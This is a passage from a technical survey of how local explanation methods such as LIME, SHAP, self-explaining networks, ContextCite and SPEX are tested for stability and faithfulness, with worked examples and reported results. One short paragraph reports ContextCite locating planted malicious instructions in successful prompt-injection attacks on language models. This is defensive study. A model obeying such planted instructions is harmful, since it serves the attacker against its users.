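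| Test accuracy | No limit | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97.6% | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 49.7% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

Two details of the measure weaken this evidence. Halving a model's output also halves its attributions, so explanations can count as more stable without becoming more consistent about which features matter. Khan and colleagues also treated two inputs as similar if their distance was below the median for the training data, so about half of all pairs qualified.

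Khan and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on four tabular datasets and found no consistent winner. LIME was more stable on all four when the model was a neural network, while SHAP was more stable on three when it was a logistic regression. Using an older measure of stability reversed the ranking in three of the eight comparisons. They add that tabular LIME with bins fails their test however smooth the model is.

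### Should an explanation be stable?

*ExSum* gives the example of a decision tree that sends values of 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches, so the two values need different explanations. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) makes the same objection to stability tests in general, arguing that attributions may change because the model's reasoning has changed. Most tests check only that the predicted class stays the same. This is weak evidence that the reasoning is unchanged, because a classifier reduces a complicated calculation to a choice between a few classes.

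Even nearly equal probabilities, as in the bull mastiff example, do not guarantee similar behaviour. Consider the function

$$f(x) = 0.73 + 0.0001\,\sin(10{,}000\,x).$$

The output of the model $f(x) = 0.73 + 0.0001\sin(10000x)$ always stays within 0.0001 of 0.73, but its slope swings between 1 and −1. At $x = 0$ and $x = 0.000314$, the outputs are practically equal and the slopes are opposite. Gradient explanations at these two points would therefore have opposite signs, and both would be correct.

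Averaging the slope over noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ gives practically 0 at both points, which is also correct because a change of that size hardly affects the output. The dispute over stability is therefore partly about how large a change the explanation should describe. A smoothed explanation is faithful if the user cares about changes of 0.01, but it doesn't show how the model responds to much smaller ones.

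Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss this objection. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, with different parts of the noise mattering in different images. They write that a developer debugging the classifier probably needs an explanation that includes the noise, while someone who also wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs an explanation limited to what the model uses consistently. They argue that this second kind of explanation may have to be even more stable than the model.

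The second purpose is legitimate, but it is different from faithfulness to the model. If the prediction for this image depends on background noise, an explanation that omits the noise is unfaithful. Faithfulness requires stable explanations only to the extent that the model itself behaves consistently.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that if an explanation varies much more than the model does, it must have a large error somewhere near the input. The minimum error depends on the gap between the explanation's sensitivity and the model's.

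A stable explanation can still be useless. If a method gives every input the same list of attributions, its stability ratio is 0 for any model and any number of features. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that minimising sensitivity alone leads to such constant explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones, but this can only work if something other than stability first rules out constant explanations.

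*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats the balance between faithfulness and stability as a choice that depends on the task. A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose the correct attributions of a feature are 1 for one input and −1 for its neighbour. A method chooses attributions $a$ and $b$ to minimise

$$(a-1)^2 + (b+1)^2 + \lambda(a-b)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of stability. The solution is $a = 1/(1+2\lambda)$ and $b = -a$. With $\lambda = 1$, the attributions shrink to 1/3 and −1/3, and with a very large $\lambda$ both approach 0. The two explanations become more alike by moving away from the correct values.

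Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that this conflict between robustness and faithfulness exists for SmoothGrad. If the model is robust, its explanations are robust too, with no loss of faithfulness. For other models, smoothing always makes the explanations more robust but can make them less faithful. Experiments with six explanation methods and four types of network supported their theory. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* likewise finds that more robust saliency maps describe the model less accurately.

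Measured stability also depends on the choice of neighbours. Vascotto and colleagues test only altered inputs that resemble real data, and they expect explanations to be more stable on these than on arbitrarily altered inputs. An explanation that changes only on impossible inputs may be good enough for ordinary use, but that instability would still be a weakness if someone were trying to manipulate the explanation.

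### Networks built to explain themselves

Since the stability of an explanation depends on the model, one remedy is to train a different model. In their second paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose self-explaining neural networks, whose simplest form is

$$f(x) = \theta(x)\cdot h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

Here $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present in the input, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the weight of that concept. The concepts can be the original features or, to reduce the number of items to explain, a small number of patterns that the network learns. Users can see what a learned concept represents by looking at the training examples that activate it most strongly. In one network trained on digits, a concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in sevens.

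The formula alone guarantees very little. With the original features as concepts, the product $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 1)$ can have weights of $(1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ or $(0.5, 1)$. All three give the correct output of 2, and none equals the slopes, which are 1 and 2. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal L_\theta = \bigl\|\nabla f(x) - \theta(x)^{\mathsf T} J_h(x)\bigr\|,$$

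where $J_h$ contains the slopes of the concepts. The penalty is small when the network behaves locally like a linear model with weights $\theta(x)$. By the product rule, it equals the length of $\sum_i h_i(x)\nabla\theta_i(x)$, so it discourages weights that change quickly.

However, the changes in different weights can cancel in that sum. For example, the function $f(x) = \sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$ with weights $\theta(x) = x/f(x)$ has a penalty of 0 everywhere except at the origin, where the weights are undefined. Its weights are $(1, 0)$ at the point $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(0, 0.01)$, which gives a stability ratio of 100. The penalty makes stable weights more likely but does not guarantee them, even during training.

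The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in the tests. On MNIST, accuracy was 99.1 per cent without it and 98.7 per cent at its strongest setting. On COMPAS, a self-explaining network reached 82.0 per cent and logistic regression reached 78.5 per cent. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that their networks were consistently and substantially more stable than all the other methods they tested.

On the tabular data, where the concepts were the original features, the search put self-explaining networks at a disadvantage because it could follow gradients to find their worst neighbours, but had to find those of LIME and SHAP by trial and error. The comparison is less convincing for the digits, because the ratio divides by the change in the concepts for self-explaining networks and by the change in the pixels for the other methods. If a small change to the image changes the concepts a lot, the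 ratio falls and the network looks more stable.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this gap. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST, then altered each pixel by up to 0.3 to find images that kept their predicted digit but changed their concepts. In one case, an altered image of a nine had concepts close to those of a two, though the network still predicted nine and the weights $\theta$ hardly changed. Across the test set, an altered image's concepts were generally closer to those of an image of a different digit than an unaltered image's concepts were to those of its nearest match of the same digit.

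Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, an earlier network that explains a prediction by its distance from 15 learned examples. The network's weights are the same for every input, so its stability ratio is exactly 0. For an unaltered image of a two, the nearest example was another two, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the nearest example was a zero, at a distance of 0.94, although the network still predicted two. They recommend making the concepts themselves stable, by training on images altered in this way or by limiting how fast $h(x)$ can change with the input.

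## How faithfulness is tested, and what the tests miss

A stability test cannot detect an explanation that is consistently wrong, so researchers test faithfulness separately. The correct attributions for a black-box model are unknown, so most tests query the model on altered inputs and compare its outputs with what the explanation implies. The score depends on which altered inputs the tester chooses and how the tester interprets the explanation.

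### Squared error on held-out inputs

The most direct test queries the surrogate and the black-box model on inputs that played no part in the fit. For a surrogate $g$ and test inputs $z$ from a distribution $\mu$, the average squared error and $R^2$ are

$$D_\mu(g,f) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\bigl[(g(z)-f(z))^2\bigr], \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{\mathrm{Var}_\mu(f)}.$$

A negative $R^2$ means that the surrogate does worse than a constant guess of the average output.

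The tangent surrogate for the product $x_1x_2$ at $(2,1)$, which is $x_1+2x_2-2$, gets very different scores under different test distributions:

| Test inputs | Squared error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 around the input | 0.0001 | 0.998 |
| Gaussian noise of 1 around the input | 1 | 0.83 |
| The four on/off copies, with 0 for an absent feature | 1 | −0.33 |
| Independent normal data with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 10 | −9 |

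The surrogate and its attributions are the same in every row. A reader learns little from $R^2 = 0.998$ or $R^2 = -9$ without knowing the distribution it was computed on.

The error at the explained input, $|g(x)-f(x)|$, avoids this choice and takes a single query. Here it is 0 in all four cases. But a surrogate that outputs 2 everywhere and gives both features an attribution of 0 also has an error of 0, because the test only checks the output at $x$, not the slopes.

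A higher $R^2$ can accompany a worse explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, used LIME to explain one prediction of a decision tree that identifies medieval copyists from ten measurements of their writing. With the original measurements, LIME ranked the features in the tree's rules highest and gave them the right signs, yet its average $R^2$ was only 0.13. They then set three randomly chosen features to −10, far outside the data. The $R^2$ rose to 0.39, but LIME got several signs wrong. The tree's output probably varies less around the altered input, which makes it easier to approximate.

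### When most test inputs lie far away

An average over a neighbourhood can hide large errors close to the explained input. If a tester divides the neighbourhood into regions $A_1,\dots,A_K$, the overall error is

$$D_\mu(g,f) = \sum_{k=1}^K \mu(A_k)\,D_{\mu(\cdot\mid A_k)}(g,f),$$

so each region counts in proportion to its share of the test inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured the effect with two features. He trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points and chose 50 inputs where its probability was close to 0.5. For each one, he fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 copies with Gaussian noise of 1 and tested it on 4,500 new copies:

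| Distance from the explained input | Share of test copies | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All copies | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The last column is Target-Model Skill, which compares the surrogate's error with that of a stated reference predictor $r$:

$$\mathrm{TMS}_\mu(g;r) = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}.$$

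Burger's reference was a constant, the network's average probability on the fitting copies. If the reference $r$ is instead the network's average probability on the test inputs, skill equals $R^2$.

The error near the input was twice the overall error. At the explained inputs themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The size of this gap is specific to the set-up, because Burger picked inputs on the decision boundary, where the network is hardest to imitate, and used noise wide enough to cover much of the data.

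The weighting problem is general and gets worse with more features. With the same noise and ten features, only about six copies in a million lie within 0.7 of the input, and about 1.5 in a billion within 0.3. If the errors in the three regions stayed the same, the overall error would be 0.044, and it would hardly change even if the surrogate were completely wrong near the input. A tester who wants to measure the error near the input has to draw test inputs there deliberately.

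### Three diagnostics and the Adult experiment

Burger recommends three separate diagnostics: the surrogate's fidelity, the validity of the perturbed inputs, and the explanation's sensitivity to sampling. He advises against merging them into one score because their relative importance depends on the application.

Validity is the share of perturbed inputs that satisfy stated constraints. Burger tested it on Adult, a census table for predicting income. With five numerical columns, independent Gaussian noise broke a physical constraint in 72.9 per cent of perturbed inputs, and noise that preserved the columns' covariances did so in 73.2 per cent. Most violations were negative capital gains or losses. If a person has zero in both columns, noise makes at least one of them negative three times out of four. With six columns that included age and weekly hours but not capital gains and losses, LIME's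 own sampler broke a physical constraint in only 0.2 per cent of perturbed inputs, so the rate depends heavily on which columns the table contains.

Perturbed copies of an input can also satisfy every constraint and still be unusual. For two almost perfectly correlated measurements of breast tumours, adding noise to each independently put 66.4 per cent of copies in regions with little data, compared with 11.7 per cent when the noise preserved the correlation. For a weakly correlated pair, both rates were about 7 per cent.

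To measure sensitivity, Burger split the Adult data in ten different ways, trained a random forest on each split and explained 25 predictions from each, 250 in all. The explanations used six features: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and household relationship. For each prediction he fitted LIME's weighted ridge regression, without bins, to 1,500 samples from one of six sources:

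- The joint reference draws complete records from the 150 training records nearest to the explained input.
- The joint redraw repeats this with new random draws.
- Three shuffled versions permute the numerical columns, the categorical columns or all columns of the reference sample, which breaks the relations between them.
- Native LIME uses the software's own sampler, which draws on statistics of the whole training table.

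| Sampler | Squared error | Error at the input | Coefficient distance | Top feature changed | Flagged as unusual | Outputs outside 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reference | 0.0064 | 0.043 | 0 | 0% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Joint redraw | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 8.0% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Numerical shuffle | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 16.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Categorical shuffle | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 17.6% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
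| All-feature shuffle | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 20.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Native LIME | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 0.247 | 90.0% | 35.9% | 18.1% |

The squared error is averaged over the 50 held-out real records nearest the explained input. The error at the input is the absolute difference between the surrogate's and the forest's outputs for that input. Coefficient distance is the Euclidean distance from the joint reference's six coefficients, and the next column gives the share of predictions for which a different feature has the largest coefficient. A detector flags samples unusually far from real records, but it also flags 10.1 per cent of held-out real records. The last column counts surrogate outputs that cannot be probabilities.

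Shuffling all the columns changed the top feature in a fifth of the explanations, compared with 8 per cent for a new random draw alone. Shuffling barely changed the squared error, and it reduced the error at the explained input. Held-out error therefore gives a user no reason to prefer one of these lists of attributions to another.

Native LIME had 2.7 times the squared error of the joint reference, and its average error was higher in all ten splits. However, the comparison favours surrogates fitted to nearby real records, because the test records come from the same kind of neighbourhood as the other five methods' samples, while native LIME samples much more widely. The 90 per cent figure measures disagreement with the joint reference, which is not known to be correct. Burger says that the comparison does not isolate a cause, and a test with six features cannot show an effect of dimension.

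### Removing and restoring features

Deletion and insertion curves need only a ranking of the features. For deletion, the tester removes features from the top of the ranking downwards and records the model's output after each step. For insertion, the tester starts with every feature missing and restores them in the same order. If $T_i$ contains the $i$ highest-ranked features, the areas under the two curves are

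$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d f(x_{\setminus T_i}), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d f(x_{T_i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus T}$ lacks the features in $T$ and $x_T$ keeps only those. A good ranking should give a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

Only the order of the attributions matters, so 3, 2 and 1 score the same as 100, 2 and 1. Redundant features can also make a correct ranking look poor, because removing only one of them does not change the model's output.

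Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show that a tester can estimate these areas with little computation by evaluating a random selection of steps instead of all $d$. For outputs between 0 and 1, their bound implies that 185 steps give the area to within 0.1 with 95 per cent probability, however many features there are. They also trained a network to produce rankings with a large insertion area. A high score on that test is weak evidence of faithfulness because the network was trained for it, although they report good results on other measures too. The top features in the best ranking form the best set of every size only if each best set contains the smaller ones. If the best single feature is not in the best pair, no ranking can put that feature first and that pair in the first two places.

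The choice of replacement value can decide whether the test separates good rankings from bad ones. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested heat maps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans, using 116 test scans. These are some of their deletion areas, where lower is better:

| Ranking of image patches | Black patches | Scan's minimum intensity | Patches masked inside the network |
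|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The "black" used to replace patches lies far outside the scans' intensity range, and blacking out patches at random lowers the network's confidence almost as fast as blacking them out in the order given by the best ranking. Masking patches inside the network avoids adding strange pixels, and the gap between random order and the best methods grows to 0.18. Which of the two best methods comes out ahead also depends on the replacement, but those differences are within the margin of error.

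For some models, removal tests cannot show which feature ranking is more faithful. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), the fidelity score for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, was about 0.62 whether the test removed the top 3 features or the top 82, and SHAP and LIME got practically the same score at every step.

A removal test also favours explanation methods that work by removal. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, it often scored between 0.98 and 1 on a metric that works in much the same way. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) tested fidelity with the same removal procedure used by all but one of the explanation methods it compared. Two methods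 with clearly different rankings could still get nearly the same fidelity score.

### Infidelity, and why the tests disagree

Infidelity also tests the sizes of the attributions. For a list of attributions $\phi$ and a random change $I$ to the input, it is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi\cdot I - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Infidelity is the average squared error when attributions are used to predict how much the output will fall under a perturbation $I$. Its weakness is that it depends on the distribution of $I$. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(2,1)$, using the slopes 1 and 2 as attributions gives an infidelity of 0 if $I$ sets one feature at a time to zero. If $I$ sets both to zero, the predicted fall is 4 but the actual fall is 2, so the infidelity is 4. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez point out that different attribution methods are optimal under different distributions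 of $I$.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four on/off features to show how tests can contradict one another. Its output is 20 when all four are present, and removing a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compared infidelity with two tests of the two highest-ranked features. Sufficiency is the fall in output when only those two remain, and comprehensiveness is the fall when those two are missing:

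| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each list scores best on one test. The results conflict because the features interact. Removing the last two features separately causes drops of 2 and 1, but removing both causes a drop of 19. If the effects added up, the top list would score best on all three tests.

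Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is meant to show. A list of attributions may be meant to predict changes in the output, to name the features the prediction depends on, or to name features that are enough to support the prediction. They apply this to the notices US lenders must send stating their main reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley contributions relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this amounts to choosing the notice that scores best on one particular correlation test, so a lender who adopts the procedure also adopts a definition of faithfulness.

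Published comparisons show similar conflicts. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that scored highest on one metric often scored lowest on another. They advise researchers to report several metrics and any conflicts between them. For one group of models, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics* reports average scores of 0.12 for LIME, 0.42 for KernelSHAP and 0.83 for feature ablation on a correlation-type faithfulness metric. On a removal curve, the same methods scored 0.446, 0.448 and 0.440.

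### Models with known attributions

A tester can avoid indirect measures by explaining a model whose attributions are known. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, used logistic regression and naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class. In both, the log odds of the prediction are a sum with one term per feature. For logistic regression,

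$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + \sum_{m=1}^d w_m x_m,$$

so the true attribution of feature $m$ is $w_mx_m$. They compared these terms with the explanations from LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces one feature with values from other rows. The table gives averages over 20 tabular data sets:

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Logistic regression* | | | |
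| Cosine similarity to the truth | 0.702 | 0.598 | 0.646 |
| Euclidean similarity to the truth | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.394 |
| Rank correlation with the truth | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate (low is stable) | 2.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| *Naive Bayes* | | | |
| Cosine similarity to the truth | 0.741 | 0.469 | 0.692 |
| Euclidean similarity to the truth | 0.278 | 0.253 | 0.274 |
| Rank correlation with the truth | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
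| Local Lipschitz estimate (low is stable) | 2.62 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

(The paper labels the cosine and Euclidean rows inconsistently, but LIME leads on both.)

LIME was the least stable method, but its attributions were the closest to the true ones on two of the three measures. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy are separate properties. However, LIME's lead on Euclidean similarity is tiny, and permutation importance was better on rank correlation, the measure they recommend. Their stability test also used only three neighbours per input, with noise as large as each feature's standard deviation, so the neighbours were not very similar to the input.

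*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics* found the reverse pattern. LIME was generally the most stable of the three methods it tested but had the lowest faithfulness scores. That benchmark ran LIME with 200 samples and a very narrow kernel, while Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues used the standard software with 5,000 samples. LIME doesn't always show either pattern, but in both cases a stability score would have been a poor guide to faithfulness.

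Even the "true" attributions depend on where each column's zero is set. Suppose a model's log odds rise by 0.1 per year of age, and the average age in the data is 40 and the minimum 20. For a 45-year-old, $w_mx_m$ is 0.5 if age is measured from the average and 2.5 if it is measured from the minimum, though the predictions are identical. This probably explains a result that puzzled Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues. Switching from standardised columns to a scale from 0 to 1 cut LIME's rank correlation for logistic regression from 0.497 to 0.150, but had little effect for naive Bayes. The naive Bayes terms are ratios of two probability densities at the same value, so rescaling a column doesn't change them.

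SHAP's low scores probably reflect the set-up, such as the replacement values or the unstandardised yes/no columns, because the exact marginal Shapley value equals the true attribution when the log odds are linear and the column is standardised.

Both models add up their features' effects on the log odds, so this test leaves out interactions, the main source of approximation error. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues present it as an early check because a method that fails on simple models is unlikely to succeed on complex ones, though passing is much weaker evidence that a method will succeed. No such check exists for most models, and *XAI-Units* (2025) describes the usual metrics as only a rough indication of how methods compare.

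### Scores and the number of features

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics* covered 32 tables with 4 to 1,776 features and found only weak to moderate correlations between the number of features and the faithfulness and stability scores. The strongest correlation, 0.71, was with complexity, which measures how evenly an explanation spreads its attributions. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of complexity, because its highest possible value is the logarithm of the number of features, or 1.4 for 4 features and 7.5 for 1,776. Only one table had more than 150 features, so the benchmark contains little evidence about high-dimensional data.

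Larger differences appear between tables of similar size. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured how well attributions ranked the features by their effect on the output. LIME's average rank correlation was 0.71 on California Housing, which has 8 features, and 0.31 on Wine Quality, which has 11. SHAP's was 0.63 on the first and 0.29 on the second. The paper attributes the gap to correlations among the wine features. That is more plausible than an effect of three extra columns, although the models differed too.

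A metric may also rank methods differently on a small test than on a larger one. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez checked whether a feature's attribution rises with the uncertainty caused by not knowing that feature. On a formula with six inputs, plain gradients scored 0.99 and integrated gradients 0.59, but on a news text in which each method credited 25 words, plain gradients scored 0.00 and integrated gradients 0.20. These are single examples from different kinds of model, but they are a reason not to choose a method based on a toy problem.

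### What measured fidelity can guarantee

Confalonieri and colleagues argue that most explanation methods cannot guarantee that an explanation is truthful or even close to the model, and that most metrics cannot reliably express this uncertainty. They write that fidelity is "solely optimizing for resemblance of the explained model".

If the surrogate's and the black-box model's outputs both lie between 0 and 1, about 18,400 independent test queries are enough to estimate the average squared error between them to within 0.01 with 95 per cent probability. This follows from a standard sampling bound and holds for any black-box model and any number of features. The estimate applies only to the stated test distribution, so Burger's separate scores for the region near the input are useful.

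Truthfulness is harder to test. In the credit example from the start, a surrogate that attributes decisions to neighbourhood wealth instead of income can match the model on every real record, so testing it on more real records will not reveal the mistake. Burger's sensitivity diagnostic can warn of this. If breaking the relations between columns changes the top feature but not the held-out error, that error cannot show which features the model uses.

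## Explaining language model outputs over long prompts

Prompts for language models can contain far more features than most tables and images discussed so far. An explanation can treat each word, sentence or document of a prompt as a feature that a perturbed copy keeps or removes. The output to explain is usually the probability of the answer the model gave to the full prompt. A prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples, so no method can test every combination. A surrogate can still work at this scale if the answer depends on only a few features or a few combinations.

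### Finding a few relevant sentences

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) adapts LIME to answers based on documents in the prompt. It makes copies of the documents, leaving out each sentence with probability 1/2. For each copy, it runs the model once, without generating new text, to compute the probability $p$ that the model would produce its original answer word for word. It then fits a lasso regression that predicts the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, from which sentences each copy keeps, and uses each sentence's coefficient as its attribution.

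Whether two sentences interact can depend on this choice of scale. Suppose the odds of the answer are 1 to 100 with neither sentence, 1 to 10 with either one, and 1 to 1 with both. Adding the first sentence raises the probability by about 0.08 and adding the second raises it by 0.41, but each adds 2.3 to the log odds. A weighted sum therefore fits the log odds exactly but fits the probabilities poorly.

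ContextCite weights every copy equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original. A typical copy of a 98-sentence document lacks about 49 sentences, so the attributions describe average effects when about half the document is missing. As with the on/off rules discussed earlier, if an answer needs two particular sentences, each sentence's attribution is only half the effect of removing it from the full document.

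The number of queries can be much smaller than the number of sentences. If only one sentence matters, the probability of the answer falls whenever a copy lacks that sentence, so each random copy rules out about half of the remaining candidates. About 7 queries narrow 100 sentences down to one, and about 10 do the same for 1,000. Ordinary least squares would need at least 101 and 1,001 queries, because it has to determine a weight for every sentence plus an intercept. For $k$ relevant sentences among $d$, Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a standard result that the lasso needs on the order of $k\log d$ queries. This number doubles if $k$ doubles or if $d$ grows from 100 to 10,000.

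This result assumes that the copies drop sentences independently, that only $k$ sentences have an effect and that their effects are nearly additive. Repeated information breaks the last assumption. Suppose five sentences state the same fact and the model gives its answer as long as any of them remains. A random copy lacks all five with probability 1/32. With 32 queries, there is a 36 per cent chance that no copy lacks all five, in which case the output never changes and every attribution is 0. With unlimited queries, each of the five sentences gets an attribution equal to 1/16 of the effect of removing them all, and the surrogate explains 16 per cent of the variance.

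Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention repeated information as a likely cause of failure and suggest testing the surrogate on a few held-out copies. In this example, a test on ten held-out copies would miss the problem 73 per cent of the time, because none of the ten would lack all five sentences.

### Tests of ContextCite

In a news summarisation task and a question-answering task with Llama-3-8B, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the probability of a statement in the response at least twofold. The number of relevant sentences was often small, even in long documents. However, this test can understate how much of the prompt the model uses. If a prompt contained the same sentence five times, the test would count none of the copies as relevant, because removing one leaves the other four.

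They then tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The data set with the longest documents averaged 166 sentences per document, with a maximum of 872. One test removed the one, three or five highest-ranked sentences and measured the fall in the log probability of the original statement. The other made copies with random sentences removed and measured the rank correlation, across copies, between the sum of the remaining sentences' attributions and the statement's actual probability.

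With 32 queries, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed rankings based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity, and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. The removal test is better evidence about local effects than the correlation test because it leaves the rest of the document intact, while the correlation test uses the same kind of half-empty documents used to fit the surrogate.

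ContextCite also ranked a planted malicious instruction first in more than 95 per cent of successful attacks on the models. Such an instruction is easy to identify because a single sentence controls the answer. Two of the four test sets were also small, with only 20 and 22 examples. In one apparent failure, ContextCite attributed a refusal to summarise an article about a town to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation rather than to the planted text, but the model refused to summarise the article even without the planted text.

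On reading-comprehension questions, the rank correlation was lower when the features were single words than when they were sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do. Dependence on many words would raise $k$ and the number of queries needed, while dependence between words would leave an error that more queries cannot remove.

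### Recovering combinations of features

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a review that says an actor's performance "never fails to impress". Linear methods assign positive attributions to "never" and "fails" separately, although the positive meaning comes from the pair. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) looks for such combinations without listing all of them. It writes the model's output for a copy that keeps the features in $S$ as

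$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T),$$

where $T$ runs over all $2^d$ sets of features. Each set has a coefficient $F(T)$, which counts positively if the copy keeps an even number of the set's features and negatively if it keeps an odd number.

Suppose an answer needs two sentences, and the output is 1 if a copy keeps both and 0 otherwise. The coefficients are 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each single sentence and 1/4 for the pair. These four terms add up to 1 if a copy keeps both sentences and cancel to 0 otherwise. Any set that contains another sentence has a coefficient of 0. A set's squared coefficient also shows how much a surrogate loses by leaving that set out.

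SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these belong to small sets of features. In the reported experiments, it was set up to find sets of up to about five features. The assumption excludes some simple rules, such as one that requires ten sentences to be present, which has 1,024 coefficients of equal size.

The search relies on carefully chosen copies:

1. SPEX picks eight random groups of features and runs the model on all 256 combinations of switching the groups. A fast calculation turns the 256 outputs into 256 sums, each of which combines the coefficients of many sets. If 80 coefficients are large, about three quarters of them are the only large one in their sum.
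2. SPEX repeats the 256 queries with some additional features switched. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of the switched features. To identify a single feature among 1,000, ten repetitions are enough, because the ten signs can spell out the feature's number in binary. For sets of up to five features, SPEX uses an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication, which takes about 50 repetitions.
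3. SPEX does all this for three different choices of groups. It subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other sums that contain it, which can isolate further coefficients.

For 467 to 973 features, this comes to $3 \times 256 \times 51 = 39{,}168$ queries. This number grows slowly with $d$ but is more than a thousand times the 32 queries that ContextCite used.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT and on two question-answering tasks with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. DROP requires counting or arithmetic, and HotpotQA requires facts from several articles. They measured $R^2$ on 10,000 new random copies per example:

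| Task | Features | Queries | $R^2$, LIME | $R^2$, SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 28,000–31,000 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
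| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 16,000–22,000 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The linear surrogate fits long film reviews worse than short ones, but it fits long inputs better on both question-answering tasks, so here too its fit has no consistent relationship with the number of features. SPEX has the higher $R^2$ in every row, but by less for the longest inputs than for the shortest. In film reviews, SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients for the shortest texts and 82 for the longest, so it probably missed many interactions in long texts. The perfect score for the shortest reviews is expected because 14 words have only 16,384 possible copies.

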